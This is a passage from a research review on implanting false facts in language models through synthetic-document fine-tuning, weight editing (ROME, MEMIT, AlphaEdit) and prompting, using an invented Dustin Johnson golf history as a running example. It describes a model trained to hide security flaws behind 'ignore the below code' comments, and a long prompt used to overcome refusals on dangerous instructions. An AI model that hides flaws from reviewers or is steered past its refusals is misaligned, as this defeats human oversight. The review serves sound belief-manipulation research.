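| Generative Distinguish | Reads both universe contexts and reasons about which is more likely to be true | The two accounts of Johnson's decision, side by side |

MCQ Knowledge is the easiest test to pass without believing the false facts. Unmodified models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing because they could sometimes work out the intended answer from the wording. Generative Distinguish is the strictest test because its prompt includes the truth. Slocum and colleagues later used the same test and called it Context Comparison.

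The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and 40,000 documents. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They had four false facts in each of three categories:

- events after the knowledge cutoff, such as President Trump announcing a $5 billion AI project called Gateway instead of the $500 billion Stargate
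- events before the cutoff, such as twelve countries bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder
- egregious falsehoods, such as sums having different answers in different places

The trained models adopted most of the facts but not the most egregious ones. Scores on Generative Distinguish fell with each less plausible category of facts.

In every model tested, belief grew stronger as the number of documents rose from 10,000 to 80,000. In Llama, extra passes through the same documents also strengthened belief. For real events after the training cutoff, synthetic documents worked about as well as genuine news reports with the same total number of tokens, so the artificial style doesn't seem to hurt much.

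Larger models were no harder to change. Wang and colleagues trained three Claude models of increasing capability on the egregious facts and found that belief stayed roughly constant. Scores stayed level or rose in the GPT family and in a set of models that differed only in size. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern in open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so the trend is only modest evidence about current models.

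Wang and colleagues also tested whether prompting could weaken the injected beliefs. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles lowered its Generative Distinguish scores only slightly. Supplying the true universe context had a larger effect, reversing the model's choices on MCQ Distinguish, though it changed the open-ended answers less. Prompts in a scenario test, including any background material, should therefore leave out details from the real history.

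The model's internal activations were consistent with its answers. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate correct from incorrect translations between English and Spanish. When they applied it to the injected facts, the probe overall rated the false statements as more likely to be true than their real counterparts.

None of the four measures prompts the model for a text in which the event is just background. The closest thing in the study is a coding experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false fact that human reviewers always skip code that comes after a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added these comments to its programs, as though reviewers would then skip the code.

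Yet the model's Generative Distinguish score for this fact was close to zero. When it read the two accounts side by side, it almost always recognised the false one, but it still used the false fact when writing code. A researcher who filtered facts with the strictest of the four measures would have discarded this one before running any scenarios. But the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary, because stating the fact in the prompt produced the same behaviour.

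In another experiment, they trained models on false instructions for dangerous tasks, then used a very long prompt to overcome the models' refusals. The models almost always gave the false instructions instead of the real ones they had learned earlier. One recipe for a petrol bomb listed orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. These responses are longer than quiz answers, but the request still named the subject of the training documents.

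### What makes the documents work

To see which document qualities matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, referred to it vaguely and contained obvious placeholders. They had Claude improve different features separately. Making the documents agree with the universe context and making them state its content more directly each produced a large gain. Making them look more realistic mattered much less.

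The apparent authority of the sources made no difference. Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented people and institutions in their documents with well-known ones, other believable inventions, or none at all, and the models adopted the facts equally well. Attributing a report in the Johnson story to a famous newspaper would therefore probably help little. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

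Wang and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on a million tokens of reworded universe contexts, which are consistent but less varied, scored about as well on Generative Distinguish as fine-tuning on a million tokens of finished documents. But Generative Distinguish tests the fact directly, so it doesn't measure the advantage that varied documents have in less direct tasks.

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, the models scored high on direct questions about events before the cutoff and about subtle technical falsehoods. Belief in egregious falsehoods kept increasing with more documents.

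Repeating a smaller set of documents can save money when the fact is plausible. With the number of training steps fixed, using fewer unique documents didn't reduce belief in the more plausible facts. For the claim about "ignore" comments, however, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the belief shown in open-ended answers from 80% to 50%. Johnson's refusal is one of the plausible facts, so a few thousand documents might be enough for direct questions about it. The season review may need more, because a smaller set has less variety.

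Format also had some effect. Plain explanatory passages did worse than invented documents with the same number of tokens. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, but only if the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words.

The documents contained words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and asking trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the injected fact. Slocum and colleagues advise making sure that the model writing the documents doesn't describe the fact as unexpected. In a world where Johnson stayed, a reporter in 2023 would have no reason to keep calling his decision stunning. A season preview that does so may follow the false account, but it suggests that the model is copying the tone of its training documents.

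### Why training on a news item trails reading it

SDF needs so many documents because training on a bare statement works badly. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) compared models trained on a news item with models given the item in their prompt. Its dataset contains 75 hypothetical news items, each with five multiple-choice questions that depend on it. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. To answer one of the questions, the model must work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

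In the simplest form of training, a simulated user asks for news about a topic and the model learns to reply with the news item. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters answered most questions well when the item was in the prompt, but did poorly after this training. Smaller models often answered wrongly even when the item was in the prompt.

A possible reason is that the loss rewards the model for repeating the definition when someone asks for news, but not for working out that 3 and 4 give 28. A model with the definition in its prompt can apply it directly, whereas a model that has undergone simple fine-tuning has to recall it when asked a question that looks nothing like the training conversation.

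To narrow the gap, Park and colleagues had each model generate its own training data while the news item was in its prompt, then trained it on that data without the item. They tried three kinds of data:

- paraphrases of the item
- implications of the item
- questions about the item, which the model then answered in a separate conversation

Fine-tuning on questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and coding, it brought the larger models close to the scores they achieved with the item in the prompt. The gains were smaller for discoveries, records and world events. Paraphrases were ineffective in a 14-billion-parameter model whose training was followed closely.

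This result is discouraging for false histories, which resemble the world events more than the mathematics. The news items were also easier to accept than the Johnson story, because they were meant to add to what the model knew rather than contradict it. However, Park and colleagues used material less varied than the SDF documents, and they tested multiple-choice answers instead of scenarios.

They also found that when each training conversation began with the news item, the models learned almost nothing from the questions and answers after it. They call this *contextual shadowing*. With the item in context, the model could already predict the answers, so the loss on them was small and provided little training signal.

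A long article about Johnson could have the same weakness. If it opens with his refusal, a later sentence about the 4Aces having another captain is easy to predict and may teach the model very little. The training set could therefore include some documents that mention only a consequence of the refusal, such as a team profile that names the captain without mentioning Johnson's decision. The universe context would have to include the captain's name. These documents should supplement the ones that state the false fact directly, since direct statements clearly help.

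### Training texts labelled as false

Current evidence suggests that labeling the documents as alternate history would not alone keep the model from learning their claims as fact.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed the specific false parts. Both notices weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model readily identified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

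Experiments in 2026 used even stronger warnings and found the same effect, now called *negation neglect*. Researchers fabricated six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document with several sentences saying that the story was invented. Training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on these documents raised its average belief rate from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% for the same documents without warnings. When researchers put the documents and their warnings in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the rate was 15.3%.

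Training on documents that described a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, still led models to treat it as fact. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to more than 97% with every type of label in that experiment.

The wording of the denial mattered more than the number of warnings. Adding corrections that stated the truth, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief to 39.9%. When the documents put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief fell to 0% for one claim and 7% for another, possibly because a separate warning leaves the false sentence intact and the model still learns to predict it.

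An "alternate history" label is most like the fiction label, so labelled documents about Johnson would probably inject the story almost as well as unlabelled ones. This is a problem for someone who wants to train a model on alternate-history novels without damaging its knowledge of the real past. Adding texts that explicitly state that Johnson joined LIV would be safer than relying on a label.

Models can still learn that something is fiction. They treat Harry Potter as fictional, perhaps because so many texts discuss him as a character. They may also treat a sufficiently extreme story as fiction when it isn't labeled as such. In an informal trial, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.5 on an account of an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often mentioned the earthquake and then classified it as fiction, for example as the plot of the film *San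 Andreas*.

An instruction to pretend has a different effect from a label. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations under a standing prompt that called the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer showed belief in the facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role, not what it says in its normal, truthful character. A similar instruction placed in front of documents prevented belief less effectively. For alternate history, then, "write as if Johnson had stayed" may protect the real account better than a heading that calls the text imaginary, provided the training uses conversations.

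### How long an injected fact lasts

Models often undergo more training after an injection, which may erase the false fact. Sun, Miller and colleagues tested this in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) with five fabricated facts, each written as a paragraph in 200 different phrasings. Every paragraph contained four to six keywords that contradicted common knowledge in that context. For example, one paragraph dated the appearance of mammals to 79 million years ago.

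They inserted the paragraphs while PaLM-8B, a Google model, was training on ordinary instructions and answers. Then they stopped inserting them and continued the training. To measure what remained, they recorded how often the model predicted the keywords correctly, and also its perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/k) Σ log p(keyword token | preceding text)]

Here k is the number of keyword positions, so the perplexity is the exponential of the training loss on the keywords alone. Low perplexity means the model still assigns them high probability.

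After 200 presentations, the memory lasted for at least another 10,000 training steps. Even after ten presentations, the model retained some of the keywords for that long. It forgot two other versions of the paragraphs much sooner, one that used the same keywords sensibly and one with the words in random order.

This can be consistent with the finding that egregious facts are the hardest to implant, because Sun and colleagues measured whether the model could complete a familiar paragraph, not whether it treated the paragraph as true. A model may remember a bizarre claim easily and still reject it when comparing it with the real account. Johnson's refusal contradicts what the model has already learned but reads like ordinary sports news, so it is hard to say which kind of paragraph it would behave like.

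The amount of further training was also fairly small. Most experiments used two examples per step, so 10,000 steps amounted to about 20,000 examples. Sun and colleagues nearly erased the false facts with a procedure that periodically discarded all but the largest weight changes during training. When the procedure discarded 85% of the changes, the model still learned its main task about as well as before.

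In a test closer to SDF, Wang and colleagues took models with injected facts and trained them further on examples of mathematical reasoning. The measures of belief did not fall. But most of those facts have little to do with mathematics, so there was little reason to expect the training to disturb them.

Further training on related material would be a harder test. For the Johnson story, a researcher could train the model on genuine golf reports that never mention him, then rerun the same scenario prompts. If more scenarios revert to the real history, the original account was still in the weights and the new training has made it easier to retrieve. Wang and colleagues suggest going further by training the model to distinguish its injected beliefs from its true ones. If an injected fact still passed as true after that, it would be much harder to dismiss as superficial.

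## Editing facts directly in the weights

Model editing attempts to inject a false fact without synthetic documents, using a short calculation to change a small part of the weights. Most editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and replace the object. For example, they might change (Dustin Johnson, plays on, LIV Golf) to (Dustin Johnson, plays on, the PGA Tour).

### Where the edit goes

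Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. A language model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately.

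Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8%. They then restored one vector at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the vector for the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered about 9 percentage points. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers mattered much more than attention. They therefore tried to replace facts by editing one of those feed-forward parts.

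### The ROME update

A feed-forward part ends with a matrix W, which multiplies a key vector k to produce a value vector v. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the key represents the subject, "Dustin Johnson", and the value encodes what the model has learned about him.

Let the columns of K be all the existing keys and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has left W as the matrix that reproduces those values with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Such a matrix satisfies

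WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Nobody can list every key a model uses, but the calculation needs only the product C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text.

The edited matrix Ŵ must return a new value v\* for Johnson's key k\*. Many matrices would do that, and ROME picks the one with the smallest error on the old keys. Minimising the error under this constraint, with Lagrange multipliers, adds one term to the equation:

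ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Here Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the original equation, WC = VKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The correction is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA correction. But ROME calculates its correction from a formula instead of learning it from documents.

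The same formula shows how much the edit affects other subjects. For any other key k, the layer's output shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The ratio is 1 for Johnson's own key, so he receives the whole change. C⁻¹ reduces the influence of features that many keys share. For example, suppose keys have only two features, a common one for "golfer" and a rare one for "Johnson", and that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Johnson's key is (1, 1) and another golfer's is (1, 0). The other golfer receives a tenth of the change, instead of the half he would receive without C⁻¹.

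To find k\*, Meng and colleagues put 50 short random openings in front of the subject's name and averaged the resulting keys. To find v\*, they searched for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object when the vector replaces the layer's output at the end of the name. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Dustin Johnson is a", which should keep the model describing him as a golfer.

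A ROME edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues followed it with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts together. If K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, and K₀ contains the keys of facts to preserve, the basic change to a matrix is

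Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This formula balances errors on the new facts against errors on the preserved facts, usually a sample of 100,000 from Wikipedia, whereas ROME forces the layer to return the new values exactly.

Errors on preserved facts accumulate over successive edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) therefore multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys for the preserved facts. If W is the original weight matrix, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer still returns the old values for those keys. In practice this is only approximately true, because P also allows changes in directions where the preserved keys vary slightly.

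After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the new object was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of edits with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit also kept the model's text about as varied as before, while MEMIT made it much more repetitive. Slocum and colleagues later chose AlphaEdit as the editing method to compare with SDF.

### Measuring edits with CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test edits meant to make a false statement more probable than the true one. In each of its 21,919 records, the false statement starts out less probable. After an edit, the researcher compares the probabilities of the new and old answers on the original prompt, on paraphrases of it, and on prompts about similar subjects, where the old answer is still correct. ROME edits to GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable on 100% of the original prompts and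 96% of the paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing.

CounterFact also scores the consistency of generated text. The model continues a prompt that starts with the subject, and the score compares its words with those in reference texts about things that really have the new property. Each text becomes a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. ROME raised it from 31.9 to 41.9 in GPT-2 XL, on a scale where 100 means identical proportions of words.

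One of these edits changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. GPT-2 XL then wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Both statements fit the false account. But the score depends on vocabulary, so an article that called Curie a doctor and then credited him with discovering radium could also score well.

### Asking an edited model for an article

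Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) came much closer to a scenario test in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*. After editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, they would ask it separately for an article about the tower and one about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower actually stands. The second article is more revealing because the edit never mentions the park.

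Each prompt also listed properties to include, such as the city and country. This reduces the number of articles that omit the edited fact but makes the task more like a direct question. An article about the related subject counted as successful if it did not contradict the edit, so it could pass without mentioning the edited fact.

Eight graduate students in computer science rated articles on a seven-point scale, and four more replaced raters whose answers were unreliable. The articles came from Llama-2-7b-chat without an edit, the same model after a ROME edit, and the researchers, who wrote as though the edit were true. The sample included only 12 pairs of prompts, and agreement between raters was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters agreed more on whether an article reflected the edit, with an alpha of 0.55.

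The human-written articles received the highest ratings. The model edited with ROME scored higher than the unedited model on reflecting the edit and staying on topic, but lower on almost everything else.

To cover more methods, Rosati and colleagues trained a small model to predict the ratings, using scores from GPT-4 and from the students. They applied it to 300 edits with two articles each. These are its average ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat:

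| Method | Subject's article reflects the edit | Related article reflects the edit | Subject's article keeps other real facts | The two articles agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| False fact in the prompt | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

ROME and MEMIT made the false fact prominent in articles about the edited subject, but much less prominent in related articles. They also altered more of the surrounding facts. Some of these changes are appropriate, since a tower moved from France to Rome is no longer in France. But the human writers reflected the edit better than ROME did and still kept more of the real facts, which means much of the damage was avoidable.

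Among the worst articles, one had Nintendo creating the iPod in one sentence and Apple creating it in the next. After an edit gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace, the model invented a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s, while the related article still described the original Guimard. An article that placed Milan in Japan gradually became one about Tokyo.

Scores on standard short-answer tests correlated only weakly (between 0.10 and 0.17) with how well an article reflected the edit, and almost not at all with how well it kept other facts or avoided contradicting itself. A researcher who chose an editing method by its short-answer score would therefore learn very little about the scenarios the edited model would generate.

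Rosati and colleagues also found that only 8% of the CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 18% of those to Llama-2-7b-chat contradicted a fact the model already knew. Most of the others added a false fact where the model had no true one. Edits that did replace a known fact showed up slightly less well in the articles, although those articles were more consistent with other real facts. The Johnson story has to replace a known fact, so CounterFact averages probably make it look somewhat easier to inject than it is.

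### Logical consequences

A year earlier, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, had tested consequences with short questions. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, includes 2,000 recent changes recorded in the Wikidata database and 2,000 invented facts. One invented fact gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then be able to work out several other things:

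- Carminowe's siblings include Prince
- the professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's
- the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a brother called Carminowe
- Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, has the same brother

It should also remember that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister and that his mother is the same person as before.

Cohen and colleagues included only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. The editing methods still averaged only between 38% and 66%. They handled alternative names well and most other consequences badly. Famous subjects were especially hard. On questions whose answers follow logically from an edit, ROME scored 53.8% with GPT-J for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for famous ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because famous subjects are connected to more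 facts. If so, Johnson would be a difficult case.

In a sample of 200 wrong answers from an edited LLaMA model, only 20.5% reverted to the original answer. Another 45% avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown", and the rest were irrelevant or wrong in some other way. A scenario test should therefore count damaged or evasive texts as a separate category, because a low number of reversions may only mean that the edit has broken the model's knowledge of the subject.

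Newer methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, in 100 edits about popular subjects, accuracy on the logical questions was 21% with AlphaEdit, compared with 19% with MEMIT. Both scored zero on questions like the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

One limitation of RippleEdits for altered history is that it changes one fact and holds most others fixed. For example, if an edit puts Johnson on the PGA Tour in 2022, the model might be asked which tour the captain of the 4Aces played on. The benchmark still treats Johnson as the captain, so it expects the answer to be the PGA Tour. But in any sensible version of the false history, someone else is the captain and the answer is LIV Golf.

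### The same sentence before and after an edit

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so two articles can differ even if an edit had no effect. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, found a way to remove this chance variation. A model gives every possible next token a score. Choosing at random according to those scores is equivalent to adding a random number to each one and taking the highest total:

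next token = the token with the largest (score + noise)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. For an existing text, Ravfogel and colleagues sampled noise values that could have produced it. They then generated the text again with the edited model's scores and the same noise, so that any difference came from the edit.

One experiment used MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then regenerated 75 texts that had placed it in Paris, using the same sampling noise. After the edit, 54.6% of the texts placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The 45.4% is probably slightly too high as an estimate for new texts, because the sample included only texts in which the noise had already led to Paris.

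Other details changed too. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while in the new version Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as evidence that the edit was not minimal, and attribute them either to side effects or to associations the model already had with Rome. In an altered history, though, a Roman founder is a reasonable consequence of moving the Louvre to Rome. After a similar edit moved koalas to New Zealand, one regenerated text mixed the two accounts by listing Uluru, which is in Australia, among the places to see koalas in New Zealand.

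The edits also affected unrelated text. Ravfogel and colleagues used the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences as prompts and compared the continuations before and after each edit. Roughly 10% to 15% of the text differed, although almost none of the sentences related to museums or koalas.

This technique would suit a scenario test of the Johnson story. A researcher could use the edited model to regenerate the unmodified model's season review, then find the first word where the two versions differ. The technique requires access to the model's scores for every possible token, which most commercial services don't provide.

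### Retests since 2025

The studies above used models now several generations old, but later work has mostly confirmed the gap between short answers and longer text. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced much of this gap to how researchers had scored edits. Earlier tests fed the model the correct tokens as it answered and ignored anything past the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-2-7b-chat generate freely, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on real questions, compared with about 96% in conventional tests. Two weak methods lowered the average, and ROME scored 58.5%.

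Much of the problem lies in the text after the answer. With bare questions and Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95% when a judge model was given only as many tokens as the correct answer contained, but 48% when Llama continued until it stopped by itself. Llama often gave the new answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or wrong. In a scenario, such a cut-off would hide almost all of the text.

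*ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests edited models on practical instructions. One edit makes Ford the manufacturer of the Porsche Panamera, and the matching question is how to book a maintenance service for the car. For one test, GPT-4 wrote instructions based on the real fact, and the researchers cut them off just before the real object (Porsche, in this example) appeared. They then checked whether the edited model gave the new object (Ford) a higher probability than the real one. With Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from almost 100% on direct prompts to 90% on this test, and MEMIT's fell from 99% to 59%. The opening steps may have favoured the real object, because GPT-4 based them on the real fact.

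Li and colleagues also had edited models write complete instructions, and GPT-4 rated how well these matched the new fact. ROME scored 4.3 out of 7 and MEMIT 3.7, compared with 2.5 for the unedited model. As in the long-form study, these ratings correlated only weakly with results on the probability test.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. They edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". The models then also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on negated prompts like this. When they instead edited models to learn that her mother language was *not* English, the models still tended to answer "English". The edits seem to link a name to a word, largely regardless of the statement connecting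 them.

Events are harder to edit than single facts. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most methods that change weights struggled with even one event-level edit and failed almost completely after a sequence of them.

Some newer methods insert a whole passage instead of a triple. *AnyEdit* (2025) judges success by how closely the model's answers resemble the target passage in wording and meaning. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes the goal as keeping an update consistent throughout a long text such as a biography, but some of its tests also measure overlap with a reference text. A model could do well on these measures by reciting the passage, whereas in a scenario test it has to write something other than the passage.

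Models that reason before answering have more chances to recover the old fact. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), edited reasoning models often produced the correct next token but returned to outdated knowledge as they reasoned, or invented an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that reason about images. When an injected fact contradicted the picture, the model could reject the fact in its written reasoning even though the edit had worked on simpler prompts.

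### Why Johnson can still win the title

Suppose a researcher uses ROME to change Johnson's tour to the PGA Tour, then asks the model for a review of LIV Golf's first season. The request mentions LIV but not Johnson, so the model can retrieve LIV's first champion through the key for LIV, which ROME is designed to disturb as little as possible, and write that Johnson won the title in Bangkok. Once his name is in the text, the edit can take effect, and the next sentence may praise his loyalty to the PGA Tour. The review would then contradict itself, like the article in which both Nintendo and Apple created the iPod.

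The researcher could make more edits to replace the champion, the captain of the 4Aces and the winners of each team event. Many of these would need a second edit for the reverse direction, and each needs a specific replacement, because "anyone except Johnson" cannot be the object of a triple. Editing in the sentence "Dustin Johnson did not join LIV Golf" could strengthen the link between him and LIV, if it had the same effect as the negated sentences about Darrieux.

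AlphaEdit is designed to preserve Johnson's LIV title if that fact is among those in K₀. ROME and MEMIT don't guarantee this, but they also choose changes that keep the effect on other keys small. This is sensible when a developer wants to correct an isolated error. A false history requires some other facts to change as well, and none of the three formulas separates the consequences of Johnson's decision from unrelated facts.

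## Stating the false fact in the prompt

A researcher can avoid both training and editing by writing the false fact into the prompt. The weights still contain the real history, so a sentence saying that Johnson turned down LIV conflicts with what the model learned about his title. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a *context-memory conflict*, as opposed to a contradiction within the prompt or between facts stored in the weights.

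### When one sentence outweighs training

Early studies disagreed about whether models follow the prompt or their training when the two conflict. As Jeripity Venkata (2026) recounts in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when researchers swapped one name in an existing passage but left other details that fitted the original name. When researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models adopted it about 96% of the time. For the Johnson story, a consistent account of his refusal should therefore work better than a real news report with one verb changed.

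Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. For the third of the questions with the best-known subjects, both rates were about 71%.

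The instruction affected the models' answers more than anything else. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude gave the false answer 7.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.1% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

So a model can follow a prompted fact almost perfectly and still drop it after one line of instruction. Asking for an "accurate" season review might be enough to make the model credit Johnson with the title again. A long review may also resemble the conversations in which the model had already committed itself. Once it has written that Johnson played in LIV's first event, its own text supports the real history.

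A model can also appear to follow a premise because of a single word. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) gave older models a passage beginning "If cats were vegetarians" and tested whether they rated cabbages or fish as the likelier food for families to give cats. GPT-3 preferred cabbages in 71% of such items. When the next sentence began with "In reality", which makes fish the right answer, it preferred cabbages in 28%. RoBERTa, a smaller model, dropped only from 61% to 57%, so it was probably reacting to the word "vegetarians" more than to the supposition.

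### Using the premise instead of repeating it

A model can answer a direct question about the false fact by copying it from the prompt, but writing a scenario also requires facts that the false one doesn't change. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still remember that the tower is in Paris.

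The main test used yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, so guessing would score 50%. It covered GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 worked examples.

| How the premise relates to the model's knowledge | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with it | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
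| Adds to it | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts it | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | Close to 50%, slightly better after fine-tuning |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain lead to flooding? | High, and almost 100% for GPT-5 |

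When the premise contradicted a stored fact, the models' answers switched between the two. Yamin and colleagues call the failure to use a premise *context-ignoring*. In the cactus question, though, a model that accepts the premise must still decide whether heavy rain would drown the cacti, which the premise leaves open. Some of the errors may therefore come from different assumptions about what else stays the same.

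The opposite failure, *context-overfitting*, is following the premise when it is irrelevant. It appeared mainly in small models that Yamin and colleagues trained from scratch on an invented network of facts and then fine-tuned on counterfactual questions. These models soon learned to repeat the last name in the premise. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower would be, this gives the right answer when the premise is that Paris is in Italy, but not when it is that New York is in Canada. The small models never did well on irrelevant premises, even though a third of the fine-tuning examples contained them. When the counterfactual questions were part of the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question.

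In a golf scenario, context-ignoring would give Johnson the title in Bangkok, while context-overfitting should show up in the prompts about invariants.

Supplying more of the false history may not help. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports that giving models updated facts for multi-step reasoning could make them perform worse than giving them none, and that performance fell further as the number of facts grew. The models sometimes failed to use the facts and sometimes reasoned badly with them.

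Models seem to do better when the prompt contains everything the text needs. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models turned lists of facts, many of them about Czech and Slovak subjects, into prose. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main judge model rated texts based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones. The gap was three to four times as large with a different judge model, so a poor choice of judge could make the effect of false facts look much larger.

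### Where long alternate histories break down

A season review leaves most of the content to the model. The 220 questions in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) do the same. They come from sources such as the web forum AlternateHistory, and 79 of them are about history, politics and society.

Wang, Du and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. A judge model split the answer into claims, listed the causal links between them and checked whether the text supported each link; the process score is the share of links that were supported. The judge also rated the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it kept to the premise and explained the main mechanisms. The final score, out of 100, is the average of the two.

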